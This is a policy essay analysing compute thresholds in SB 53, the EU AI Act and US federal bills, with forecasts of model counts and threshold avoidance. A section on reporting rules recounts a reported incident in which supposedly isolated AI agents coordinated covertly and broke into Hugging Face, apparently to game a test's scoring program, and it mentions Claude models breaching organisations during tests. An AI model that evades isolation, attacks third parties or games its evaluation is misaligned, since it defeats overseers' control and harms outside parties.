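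In an essay linked from Nesov's comment, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, lists the delay of a pre-training run to January 2027 among the company's voluntary steps to pace AI development. Nesov expects that run to take about 1.5 × 10^27 operations, 15 times the American threshold, so the delay is not an attempt to stay below it.

When California passed SB 53, the expected problem was too many models exceeding its compute threshold. The law firm Orrick's guide, *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), explains the state's annual review as a response to "scope creep", since cheaper computing and growing investment could bring more developers under the law. If Anthropic's statement is accurate, the threshold also fails to cover some frontier models, only a year after the law passed.

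### Testing for bunching among AI models

A statistical test would use the same method as the studies of French firms and Pakistani taxpayers. A researcher would group models by training compute in equal steps on a logarithmic scale, fit a smooth curve to the groups well away from the line, and look for bunching relative to that curve. To check whether the law caused the pattern, the researcher would look for it in models that predate the law and around compute levels that no law uses.

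AI has too few models for this to work well. Suppose developers would otherwise have trained 40 models spread evenly, on a logarithmic scale, between 10^25 and 10^27 operations. With the cutoff of 1.23 from the earlier notch example, avoidance would be worthwhile for only about 1.8 of them. Even if developers scaled back every such model, the resulting gap would be poor evidence of avoidance, because chance alone would produce it about one time in six.

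Under a strict law, avoidance would be worthwhile for models up to about twice the line. About six of the 40 models would stop at the line, leaving a gap above it. A gap of that size would arise by chance only about once in 500 cases, so a researcher with exact figures could detect it, but one relying on estimates could not. Suppose the 90% band on each estimate is a factor of three either way, the best case for public data. About two of the six models that had stopped at the line would have estimates inside the gap, and errors would move in about two others from below the line and two from above the gap. The researcher would count about six models there, the same as if nobody had avoided the law. Narrowing the band to a factor of two would reduce the count only to between five and six.

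Shared assumptions make this worse. If an estimator assumes 40% utilisation for all of one company's models and actual utilisation is 25%, every estimate for that company is too high by the same factor. Nesov's revision moved a whole series of Claude models across the American threshold at once.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Basis of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10^24 | Formula, with DeepSeek's published inputs |
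| GPT-4 | About 2 × 10^25 | Epoch AI, from second-hand reports |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | Meta's own figure |
| Claude Opus 4 series | 7 × 10^25 | Nesov's revised guess, previously 3 × 10^26 |
| Grok 4 | About 5 × 10^26 | Epoch AI |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 6 × 10^26 to 1.3 × 10^27 | Outside guesses from chip supply |

Only the figures for DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B come from detailed disclosures by their developers. Both companies released their models' weights, and neither model's training compute is close to a legal threshold.

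Evidence about a single run might be more informative than the distribution. Developers usually plan a run using their own scaling laws, so a run that stopped well short of its planned token count, with total compute slightly under 10^26 operations, would deserve an explanation. So would a company's decision to train an upgrade from scratch when continuing from the existing parameters would have been cheaper. Outsiders rarely see the plans they would need to notice either case.

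### What the EU makes public

The European Commission is better placed to run such a test, because providers must notify it when a model passes 10^25. The AI Act also requires providers to keep technical documentation, including training compute, and to give it to regulators on request. These figures come from the developers' own records, which removes most of the estimation error, though the developers decide how to apply the counting rules.

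Very little of this information is public. The Act requires the Commission to publish and update a list of models with systemic risk, but the Commission does not seem to have published one. Nor does it seem to have announced how many notifications it has received, or whether any provider has argued that a model above the threshold poses no systemic risk. The list need not include compute figures, and the Act protects trade secrets. Providers of models on the market before August 2, 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, so an early list could leave out older models.

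The notifications would show a shortage of models just above 10^25 but not the matching excess just below, because a provider with a model at 9 × 10^24 has no duty to notify. The Commission would have to ask those providers for their figures.

### Why the Hugging Face incident fell outside California's law

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. METR, which investigated the incident, reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of the agents took part in the attack, apparently to find out how the test's scoring program worked.

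California concluded that SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the attack because it did not meet the law's definition of a "critical safety incident" (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). That definition is separate from the law's compute threshold. National Law Review summarises the kinds of event it covers, and the statute's text, in AGORA's archive, adds some conditions.

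| Reportable event under SB 53 | Hugging Face attack |
|---|---|
| Someone accesses, alters or steals a frontier model's weights, causing death or injury | No reported injury, and the agents attacked another company's systems |
| The developer loses control of a frontier model, causing death or injury | Loss of control, but no reported injury |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised | An autonomous cyberattack qualifies only if it contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage |
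| A frontier model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring | Arguable |

The last row arguably applies because the agents communicated in ways OpenAI had not authorised while they were supposed to be isolated. The statute excludes deception during a test designed to elicit it, but OpenAI had designed its test to elicit hacking, not deception of the company. But the deception must also show a materially increased catastrophic risk, and a company could argue that a break-in aimed at a scoring program did not.

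The vetoed SB 1047 defined reportable incidents more broadly. Companies would have had to report within 72 hours any incident that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, including a covered model acting on its own in ways no user had requested. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, told Pho that Newsom had been wrong to veto it and sign the narrower law.

The compute line might have been a second obstacle. The reporting duty concerns frontier models, and OpenAI has not published the training compute of the models behind the agents. If all of them used less than 10^26 operations, the attack would have been outside the duty even under a broad definition of an incident. But the state's stated reason was the reporting threshold. The Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which Newsom signed on September 18, asked for recommendations on expanding the definition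 of an incident to cover loss-of-control incidents like the recent ones, and it doesn't mention the compute line.

The compute threshold could matter more for an incident at Anthropic. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model were involved. If Nesov's guess about the Opus 4 series is right, Opus 4.7 is not a frontier model under SB 53. Anthropic would then not have to report a similar break-in by Opus 4.7 alone, even if California required developers to report every loss of control by a frontier model.

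### What California's review recommends

The review Newsom ordered, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, came out on November 16, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. The state's Government Operations Agency wrote it with the Office of Emergency Services and four outside experts. Its recommendations are not binding unless the legislature turns them into law.

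Wiblin's *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* explains that the proposed changes would require companies to report any loss of control, whether or not anyone was hurt. This would remove the obstacle that kept the Hugging Face attack outside the reporting duty. The deadline for most reports would fall from 15 days to two. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026) adds that whistleblower protection would extend to contractors and former employees. That would protect more of the people who know how large a training run was.

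Neither the governor's summary nor these accounts of the review mention any change to the 10^26 line. They also differ on who would have to follow the new rules. The governor's press release, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), promises baseline standards for "all AI companies", which, as worded, would apply regardless of training compute. Wiblin describes standards for every large frontier company, so the line would still determine who is covered unless the legislature also rewrote the definition of a frontier developer.

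In that case the review would give developers more reason to avoid crossing the line. SB 53 is close to the light law in the notch model, but the recommendations would make crossing the line much more burdensome by adding continuous independent testing, mandatory safety standards, a tested shutdown plan and emergency orders to stop a model. The incentive would grow mainly for large companies that have never crossed the line and for start-ups that expect their revenue to pass $500 million.

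The review also proposes a new requirement that companies tell the state every quarter how they divide their computing power, including how much goes to AI systems doing AI research. The state could cap that share. These reports could help officials check a company's claimed training totals, since a developer could not easily call a run research one quarter and leave it out of its figures the next. They would cover activities that SB 53's training count does not list, such as experiments and abandoned runs. Wiblin warns that the law would have to define AI research carefully, or companies could relabel the work.

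According to the California State Assembly analysis, amendments to SB 53 meant to address opponents' concerns excluded foundation models below the compute threshold and removed the Attorney General's power to adjust the law's scope by regulation. The statute's findings state that models behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risks and that new legislation may then be needed.

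## Forecasts of how many models the laws would cover

California's legislature wrote the 10^26 threshold into the statute, so the number of models above it depends on how much compute developers choose to use. Two groups of researchers forecast that number in spring 2025, about a month apart. Both extrapolated past trends in AI development, and neither accounted for developers changing their plans because of a law.

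### Kumar and Manning's forecast

In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning forecast model releases up to the end of 2028. They project the growth of the total computing power available for AI and estimate how much of it developers will use for training rather than for running finished models and other work. They then divide the training compute among models of different sizes, following the pattern in Epoch AI's database of notable models from 2017 to 2023, and calculate how many models of each size there will be.

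To illustrate the last step with invented figures, suppose developers use 5 × 10^27 operations for training in one year, and the largest model takes 10^27. If 80% of the total goes to models between 10^26 and 10^27, averaging 4 × 10^26, there are 10 models in that range. If another 16% goes to models between 10^25 and 10^26, averaging 4 × 10^25, there are 20 in that range.

If training compute grew fourfold the next year and the pattern stayed the same, there would still be 10 models within a factor of ten of the largest, but all of them would be above 4 × 10^26. About 12 of the 20 smaller models would also be above 10^26, if they were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. The number of new models above the fixed line would therefore rise from 10 to 22 in a year, although developers would release no more models than before.

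Kumar and Manning forecast that by the end of 2028, between 103 and 306 models will have been trained with more than 10^25 operations, and between 45 and 148 with more than 10^26. Both are 90% ranges. They also considered a threshold that moves with the frontier, covering every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest model so far. Their median forecast is that this threshold would cover 14 to 16 new models each year from 2025 to 2028.

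### Epoch AI's projection

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) starts from the largest training run instead of the total. It projects the cost of the biggest chip cluster, the computing each dollar buys and the length of the run. At the start of 2025 the biggest cluster cost about $3 billion, enough for about 83,000 H100 chips at roughly $36,000 each, including servers and networking. Running at half their 16-bit peak for 100 days, those chips would perform about 3.6 × 10^26 operations, close to Epoch AI's estimate of 4.6 × 10^26 for xAI's Grok-3.

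The researchers then project how many notable models developers will release each year, and how many of those will use more than a tenth of the compute of the largest training run. They take the shape of the training-compute distribution from models released between 2010 and 2024 and adjust it to fit these two projections. They sample a training-compute value for each future model from the adjusted distribution and count how many exceed a given threshold.

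The forecast covers three scenarios. The median one continues existing trends. In the conservative one, disappointing progress leads investors not to fund clusters much larger than those already under construction. In the aggressive one, investors expect AI to automate much of the economy soon.

| | Conservative | Median | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest cluster in 2030 | $30 billion | $200 billion | $1 trillion |
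| Notable models released in 2030 | 68 | 162 | 310 |
| Of these, models using over a tenth of the largest run's compute | 3 | 11 | 56 |
| Total above 10^26 by the start of 2027 | About 10 | About 30 | About 80 |
| Total above 10^26 by the start of 2030 | 61 | 235 | 528 |

The researchers checked the scenarios against electricity supply and lowered the spending figures because models in the median and aggressive scenarios would have needed too much power. When they tested the method using only data up to 2022, it predicted the number of new models in 2024 with an average error of 5 across the four highest thresholds. With data only up to 2019, before GPT-3, the average error was 8.5.

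The count covers training runs, so it treats DeepSeek's V3 and R1, which share a base model, as one model, though a law may treat them as two. The count also includes only notable models that developers have made public. This restriction matters little at the frontier but a lot below it. Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models above 10^23 operations in 2025 and classed only 156 of them as notable. In the median scenario, 10^26 operations is an ordinary size for a notable model by 2030, so the true number of models above that line could be well above 235.

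Compared with Kumar and Manning, Epoch AI expects more models to pass a fixed threshold but fewer developers to keep up with the leader. Its median forecast is 80 models above 10^26 at the start of 2028 and 235 at the start of 2030. Because the forecast growth speeds up but is slower than exponential, the figure for the start of 2029 must be between about 140 and 160, near the top of Kumar and Manning's range for the end of 2028. For models within a factor of ten of the largest, Epoch AI's median is 11 a year in 2030, growing by 11% a year. That implies about seven in 2026, half of Kumar and Manning's figure.

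### Lucas's argument

In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas explained why forecasts of this kind can go wrong when a policy changes. Governments were using large statistical models of the economy to compare policies. Economists fitted equations to how households and firms had responded to income, prices and taxes, then used them to calculate the effects of a proposed policy. Lucas objected that the equations described people making the best decisions they could under the old policy. A new policy changes which decisions are best, so the old equations no longer hold.

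One of his examples was a tax credit for firms that buy equipment. Economists had estimated its effect as if the credit were permanent, but the US government had introduced and withdrawn it more than once. Firms that expect a credit to end soon hurry to buy before it does, so investment rises by much more than the equations predict while the credit lasts. Another example was that unemployment had tended to be low when inflation was high. If a government deliberately keeps inflation high to reduce unemployment, people start to expect it and set wages and prices accordingly, and unemployment goes back up.

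Lucas thought the statistical models could forecast well over short periods under a stable policy and still be no help in choosing between policies. He wanted economists to model people's decisions, starting from what people want and can afford. The earlier notch calculation does this on a small scale by deriving a developer's choice of compute from its profit.

The compute forecasts depend on relations of the kind Lucas criticised, which are estimated from past behaviour and may change when policy changes. Many companies' decisions about which model sizes pay best determine how compute is divided between large and small models. Kumar and Manning measured this division for 2017 to 2023, and Epoch AI for 2010 to 2024. During almost all of that time, no law placed duties on a developer for passing 10^25 or 10^26 operations.

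### What each forecast holds fixed

| Quantity | Kumar and Manning | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| Money and chips | Projected growth in total AI compute | Projected cost of the largest cluster, varied by scenario |
| Share of compute used for training | Estimated directly | Used only in the check on electricity |
| Division of compute among models | Pattern of 2017–2023 | Pattern of 2010–2024, adjusted for the number of models near the largest |
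| Number of models a year | Follows from the division of compute | Grows 18% a year in the median scenario |
| Better algorithms | No separate term | No separate term |
| Developers' response to a compute line | No term | No term |

Epoch AI acknowledges that its model leaves out any effect regulation might have on the counts, which is the gap in the last row. Kumar and Manning's three-step calculation also leaves out this effect. A law could enter the calculation only by changing the total compute, the training share or the division among models, and Kumar and Manning project all three from other evidence.

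Epoch AI tested how much each input mattered by varying it from its lowest to its highest plausible value. In the early years, the number of models trained with nearly as much compute as the largest run matters most. Later, the results depend mainly on the total number of models and how compute is divided among them. Using the division from an unusual year can change the count by up to a factor of two. Chip prices and the length of training runs make little difference. The forecast is therefore most sensitive to developers' choices, which a law could change.

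Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* lists "tight regulation", investor sentiment, shortages of chips or energy, and the automation of AI research as the most credible reasons for growth to depart from its trend. Regulation that slows every developer would lower the number of models at every level of compute, unlike a threshold that leads some developers to make a model slightly smaller.

The same problem arises with limits that companies set for themselves. Under the OpenAI proposal that Kaplan responded to, each company would stay below a common limit, based partly on pre-training loss, until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. That would delay some of the largest runs in the forecasts. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, Kaplan invoked Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people treat it as a target. Goodhart's law is about the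 measure, while the Lucas critique is about predictions based on how people behaved before anyone set the target.

### How much avoidance would change the forecasts

A rough calculation shows how strongly developers would have to respond to the lines to change the forecasts much. Subtracting Kumar and Manning's forecast for 10^26 operations from their forecast for 10^25 leaves 58 to 158 models between the two lines, assuming the low ends of the two ranges go together and the high ends do too. Suppose these models are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. If every developer planning a model of up to r times the 10^25 line trimmed it to the line, the share of these models no longer above the line would be the base-10 logarithm of r.

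For the cutoff of 1.23 from the earlier notch example, log10(1.23) is 0.09, so 9% of the group, or 5 to 14 models, would drop out. The same calculation applies to a uniform saving in compute. If every developer could train the same models with a tenth of the operations, all 58 to 158 would fall below the threshold, and only models forecast to pass 10^26 would remain above it.

| Cut in counted compute | What might cause it | Share of the group that drops out | Models above 10^25 by the end of 2028 |
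|---|---|---|---|
| None | Forecast as published | 0 | 103–306 |
| Up to 1.23 times | Trimming a $100 million run to avoid $2 million in compliance costs | 9% | 98–292 |
| Up to 1.62 times | Trimming a $20 million run to avoid the same costs | 21% | 91–273 |
| Up to 2.03 times | Trimming a $100 million run under a strict law | 31% | 85–257 |
| 2.5 times | The saving in the MiniLLM distillation data, across all models | 40% | 80–243 |
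| 10 times | Large technical saving across all models | 100% | 45–148 |

Even the strict law changes the forecast by much less than the width of its range. A light law's effect would be hard to detect. A 9% effect would be about two of the roughly two dozen models above 10^25 FLOP that developers announced in 2024, while Epoch AI's backtest missed the number of new models that year by 5 on average.

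The first rows overstate the effect in one respect, because they include models that developers have already trained and can no longer trim. Epoch AI had identified 33 models at or above 10^25 by mid-2025, and all but two were probably below 10^26. That leaves 27 to 127 models in the group that the law could influence, and 9% of those is between 2 and 11.

In another respect they understate it, because developers train more models near the bottom of the range than near the top. If the number of models falls steadily with size, at the rate that Kumar and Manning's two forecasts imply, about 12% of the group would be within 1.23 times the line. The share is larger in Epoch AI's list, where six of the 23 models with estimates between 10^25 and 10^26 are at 1.2 × 10^25 or less. The six include Huawei's Pangu Ultra, Mistral Large and two models from Inflection, and developers trained all of them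 before the EU's duties began. At that share, trimming would remove 15 to 41 of the models in the group, which is still a fraction of the uncertainty.

The trimming rows also assume that a developer avoids the law by accepting a weaker model. If the developer can instead replace counted operations with uncounted ones at a cost premium below about 2%, the earlier calculation implies that avoidance is profitable for a run of any size. The response to the law could then be as large as the technical saving in the last row. Trimming stays small because it reduces capability, so the forecasts are much more sensitive to cheap substitutes than to the notch itself.

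A difference in counting rules could cancel out the effect of trimming. Both forecasts use Epoch AI's compute estimates, which leave out the compute used to generate synthetic data, while the EU's total includes it. For phi-4, a Microsoft model trained on an unusually large amount of synthetic text, generating the data took about 25% as much compute as pre-training. If that were typical, a model listed at 8 × 10^24 FLOP in Epoch's database would reach the EU's threshold of 10^25. If there were also as many models just below the threshold as just above it, the EU's rule would add between 6 and 15 models, about as many as trimming would remove.

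### When a technical saving lowers the count

A tenfold saving is plausible. Epoch AI cites estimates that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of 1.8 to 5.3 a year. A tenfold saving would take just under four years at the slower rate and less than a year and a half at the faster one. Even the slower rate would give a ninefold saving between early 2025 and the end of 2028, the period Kumar and Manning cover.

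But developers have had savings like these for years and have used them to train better models rather than smaller ones, and the compute in the largest runs still grew 4.6-fold a year. Past growth in compute therefore already includes the effect of past improvements in algorithms, so further improvements alone would not invalidate a forecast that extends this growth. The forecast would fail if developers began using the savings to sell cheaper models of the same ability instead of larger ones.

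Epoch AI left this out because it could not tell which way the effect would go. Faster progress could raise investment, because each new generation of models would be worth more. But if models eventually stopped improving with more compute, faster progress would bring that point closer, and investors would then presumably spend less.

Even an accurate forecast could mislead a lawmaker, because it estimates how many models a regulator would have to deal with but not how many capable ones the threshold would miss. Suppose 200 models pass 10^25 operations by the end of 2028, as forecast, while algorithms improve ninefold. A model trained with 1.2 × 10^24 operations would then be about as capable as a model at the threshold was in early 2025. Every model trained with an amount of compute between those two figures would fall outside the AI Act's presumption, and the forecast would not count it.

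### The forecasts against the counts so far

Epoch AI's list stops with models from mid-2025, and no comparable public count seems to cover 2026. It includes 33 models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP and 22 more that the researchers thought were below that threshold but could not rule out. If developers kept to their 2024 pace of about two new models a month, the total would reach about 117 by the end of 2028, near the bottom of Kumar and Manning's range. To reach the top of the range, 306, they would have to average about 6.5 a month.

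The forecasts for 10^26 look more doubtful. The median scenario projected about 10 models above that threshold at the start of 2026 and 30 a year later. In mid-2025 the list had two, Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4, and Epoch AI later added an estimate for Grok 4. Reaching 30 by January 2027 would have required about 1.6 new models a month from mid-2025.

Kumar and Manning's forecast for the moving line fits the early record better. In the first half of 2025, five models on Epoch AI's list had estimated training compute above a tenth of Grok-3's: Grok-3, GPT-4.5, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 4 Behemoth, which Meta was still training. Five others from those months, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, might have qualified but had no numerical estimate. That suggests 10 to 20 models a year, compared with Kumar and Manning's forecast of 14 to 16 and the six or seven implied by Epoch AI's median. But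 half a year is a small sample, and some of the models without estimates were made by training earlier models further, so Epoch AI would not count them separately.

Anthropic's statement of December 2026 gives some evidence about the following year. Early in 2025, Anthropic told Ethan Mollick of the Wharton School that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 model but that future models would be "much bigger", according to a correction by Mollick that the programmer and AI blogger Willison quotes. Epoch AI estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet took 3.4 × 10^25 operations to train, so a model twice as large would still have been below the American threshold. Yet McCandlish says that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 were also below it.

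McCandlish's statement also makes the earlier count less certain. Epoch AI estimated Claude Opus 4's training compute at 1.5 × 10^26, but marked the estimate as speculative and considered anything from 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26 possible. The statement does not cover that model, which Anthropic released in 2025. But if most of the models that followed it were below 10^26, it may well have been too, which would leave Grok-3 as the only model above that line on the mid-2025 list.

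Anthropic's models alone cannot show whether a forecast for the whole industry was right. IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进* reports McCandlish's view that Anthropic trains more efficiently than its competitors, though he acknowledged that he cannot see their data. Other developers might have trained many models above 10^26 FLOPs in 2026, and they would have needed about 20 among them for the median forecast to hold.

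Epoch AI inferred several of the compute estimates from benchmark scores, so they are of little use for testing the forecasts. On models whose compute is known, this method was off by a factor of 2.2 on average. It put Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B at 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, above the EU's threshold, when the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24. Because the method overestimates the compute of efficiently trained models, the count would appear to confirm the forecast even if more efficient training had left fewer models above the threshold than predicted. McCandlish said that outsiders generally overestimate how much compute Claude models take, which is consistent with this error.

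### Telling avoidance from technical change

If fewer models exceed 10^26 than forecast, there are at least three possible reasons, and each would leave different evidence. Developers may have stayed below the threshold because of the law, needed less compute, or had less money or fewer chips than the forecasters expected.

| Evidence | Avoidance | More efficient training | Less money or fewer chips |
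|---|---|---|---|
| Number of models above lines that no law uses, such as 3 × 10^26 | Close to forecast | Below forecast | Below forecast |
| Number just below the legal line | Above forecast | No special excess | No special excess |
| Ability of models for their counted compute | As expected, or higher if developers moved work into uncounted compute | Higher at every size | As expected |
| Developers with fewer large models than expected | Mainly those that had never crossed the line | All, including those the law already covered | Those with the least funding |

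Developers' internal records would sometimes be more useful than a count of covered models. A developer that replaces training operations with a separate teacher or more synthetic data will have a growing amount of compute outside its official total, while one that trains more efficiently need not. A record of all the compute used on a project, including data generation, teachers and abandoned runs, would help distinguish the two, as would the size planned for the run before legal review. To test the forecasts, a researcher would also need the actual figures for their inputs, such as the cost of the largest cluster. If spending matched the forecast but the number of models did not, the error would be in the assumptions about how developers divided their compute.

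Anthropic's disclosures are more consistent with more efficient training than with avoidance of the threshold, since McCandlish credited algorithms for much of the recent progress and the company probably had little to gain from staying below the threshold. But the compute it used to generate data and train teacher models is still unknown, so some of the compute may not have been counted in the training-compute total.

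A fourth reason, the delay of training runs, fits none of the columns well. Anthropic put off a pre-training run, probably many times larger than the American threshold, until January 2027, just after the date for which Epoch AI forecast 30 models. Such delays lower the count at a given date without any developer changing a model's size, and a researcher would have to know the dates of planned runs to separate them from the other reasons.

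The law could also affect technical progress. A developer that wants to stay below 10^26 operations has an extra reason to find methods that produce more capability per counted operation, and once it finds one, its competitors will use it too. Training runs of every size, by every developer, would then need fewer operations, and this would look like ordinary efficiency progress although the law had caused part of it. The effect is probably small while compliance is cheap. At the rental price used earlier, cutting a run from 1.5 × 10^26 to 10^26 operations saves about $75 million in compute and perhaps $2 million in compliance costs, so developers would look for such methods in any case.

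### The case for a baseline

Neither forecast should be criticised for failing to predict how developers would respond. Epoch AI projected how many models would exceed a given threshold if existing trends continued, and it said that the projection did not account for regulation. A researcher would need this kind of projection to measure avoidance. It can serve as the counterfactual, as the smooth curve does in studies of bunching, provided that its data predate the laws.

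Lucas's objection applies when someone uses such a forecast to choose a policy. Epoch AI does so to a limited extent, concluding that regulators would have to handle many models or raise their thresholds over time. The figures above suggest that this advice does not depend on how developers respond to a light law. Even if every developer trimmed its training runs as the strict-law example predicts, between 85 and 257 models would pass 10^25 by the end of 2028, compared with the 33 that Epoch AI counted in 2025. The advice is weaker if substitutes for counted compute are cheap, or if developers keep building leading models below the threshold, as Anthropic says it has.

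The baseline also gets less reliable the longer the laws are in force. Data from before August 2025 are unaffected by the EU's duties, but by 2028 they will be at least three years old, and reasoning models had only just appeared when Epoch AI's data ended. Newer data would reflect both the newer methods and the laws. Developers not subject to the laws of the EU or the three states could help to separate the two effects, but few of them train models with 10^26 operations, and most of the Chinese companies that come close are short of chips.

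## Proposals for moving or replacing the line

Since 2025, companies, members of Congress and researchers have proposed lowering the compute threshold, letting officials change it, or using something other than compute to decide which developers a law covers. Each change would block some ways of avoiding the current laws, but would give developers that want to avoid coverage something new to adjust.

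### A lower line with a size test

The *Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, June 2026) is a set of proposals written mainly for the US federal government. It would cover a company that develops models using more than 10^25 training operations if its annual AI revenue is above $500 million or its annual spending on AI research and development is above $1 billion. Covered companies would have to test their models for catastrophic risks, publish a risk report at least every six months and hire independent evaluators. Enforcement options include fines and a ban on deploying further covered models.

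A threshold of 10^25 operations would cover the models that Anthropic says it trained with less than 10^26. If Nesov's guess of about 7 × 10^25 for the Opus 4 series is right, those models used about seven times the lower threshold, and a small cut from 10^26 would not cover them. At the rates of algorithmic progress that Epoch AI cites, though, developers could match today's 10^26 models with less than 10^25 operations in only one and a half to four years. To allow for this, Anthropic suggests in its framework that an agency review the coverage criteria every year, and that lawmakers may eventually want a threshold based on capability.

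The framework also handles distillation better than the state laws do. A covered company's risk reports would have to include every model it offers to outsiders, regardless of training compute, and any substantially riskier models it uses internally. If the company sold a distilled model trained with 5 × 10^24 operations, it would not need a system card (the detailed document that accompanies a covered model), but it would still have to publicly assess the model's risks. A large company would therefore gain little from distilling its own larger models or keeping its next model just under the threshold.

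For large companies, the size test would matter much more than the compute line. At the rental price used earlier, a run of 10^25 operations costs about $15 million, or 1.5% of a $1 billion research budget. A company with that budget would be unlikely to weaken its models to stay below the line. It could more easily dispute how much of its revenue comes from AI. For example, if an office-software company adds a chatbot to its subscription without raising the price, the rule would need a way to decide how much of the subscription counts as AI revenue. The framework's scope provision also doesn't mention affiliates, so a corporate group might try to divide its spending between subsidiaries.

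The framework would not cover a small company with a very large model at all. A training run of 2 × 10^26 operations would cost roughly $300 million, so a well-funded start-up could afford one and still spend less than $1 billion a year on research. SB 53 currently requires such a company to publish a transparency report and report safety incidents.

### Sacks's objection

Anthropic then turned the framework into a draft federal bill and shared it with a few congressional offices. Politico published the draft on October 16, 2026. Within a day, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected to its 10^25 line. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes the start of his post, where he accepted that some of the ideas could be reasonable for "true frontier companies" but predicted that the bill would "eventually sweep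 in most of Silicon Valley".

He returned to the subject on November 30. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, he said that 10^25 was about 100 times below the roughly 10^27 operations used to train the leading models. He argued that smaller firms and independent developers would also bear the cost of the rules, which richer companies could absorb more easily.

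The comparison with 10^27 fits outsiders' guesses about Mythos's training compute, but it doesn't fit every leading model. Four days later, Anthropic's McCandlish said that Claude models that had pushed the frontier had used less than 10^26. Sacks's point about costs is better supported. In the notch example, the same $2 million compliance bill distorted the plans of a developer with a $20 million training budget much more than those of a developer with $100 million.

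A size test answers most of this objection, because a start-up that trains a model with 3 × 10^25 operations but has $50 million in AI revenue and a $200 million research budget would have no obligations. *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a summary by the law firm Baker Botts, describes the draft as putting the framework's ideas into law and the framework as covering only the largest developers. If the draft keeps that rule, it does not threaten independent developers.

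Sacks's word "eventually" is harder to answer, because the rules would cover more companies over time even if nobody changed them. A start-up whose AI revenue triples every year would go from $50 million to $500 million in a little over two years. The framework adjusts the $500 million for inflation, but at 3% a year that adds only about $30 million over the same period. It doesn't adjust the $1 billion figure for research, so inflation would slowly lower that figure in real terms. Cheaper computing would also put 10^25 operations within reach of many more firms.

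Established software companies could also be covered if they use open models. Suppose a company with $600 million in AI revenue downloads a model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations and fine-tunes it slightly. The framework doesn't specify whether the company has then developed a model "requiring" more than 10^25 operations. If it has, the rule could cover many companies not usually considered frontier developers, which is the strongest support for Sacks's prediction. A rule like the EU's, which ignores modifications that use less than a third of the original model's compute, would exclude such companies.

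Anthropic's leaked draft bill seems to give officials little power to raise or lower the line. Mowshowitz, in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, who called rulemaking power "almost nonexistent" in the draft. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, points out that the draft would override the state frontier laws, leaving Congress as the only route to stronger rules. A line fixed at 10^25 would miss more efficient models each year while covering more companies as they grew.

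Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that Anthropic has promised changes to its draft bill. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, reprints the reply by Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs. Cimino listed four main criticisms, none of them about where to put the compute line. They concerned the override of state law, the power to block models, the level of harm that counts as catastrophic, and whether the draft reflected the summer's incidents.

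### The FRONTIER Act

The main rival bill in Congress, the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), keeps the states' figure. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July. Every frontier developer would have to produce transparency reports, and bigger companies would face further requirements.

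| Company | Test, over the previous three years | Added duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | None beyond the 10^26 line | Transparency reports, incident reports |
| Large frontier developer | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Safety framework, yearly audit, registration |
| Very large frontier developer | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Continuing assessment by a licensed outside body |

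A company has to meet both halves of each test, so it can avoid a tier by keeping one figure low. A laboratory that had raised and spent $12 billion without selling anything would stay in the lowest tier. Anthropic's framework would cover the same laboratory if it spent more than $1 billion a year on research, because meeting either the revenue or the research spending threshold is enough.

The FRONTIER Act adds affiliates' revenue and spending to the company's own, which should stop a group from dividing itself up. But the bill defines an affiliate only by control "through an intermediary", so read literally, it leaves out directly owned subsidiaries, probably because of a drafting slip. Another definition could matter when a developer expands a trained model into a larger one. The bill's compute total includes any "substantial modification" of an earlier model, but the bill defines that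 term as a significant change in how a model is deployed, such as releasing its weights. A developer could argue that expansion is neither fine-tuning nor a change in deployment, and leave the original training out of the count. California's phrase, "other material modifications", has no such definition.

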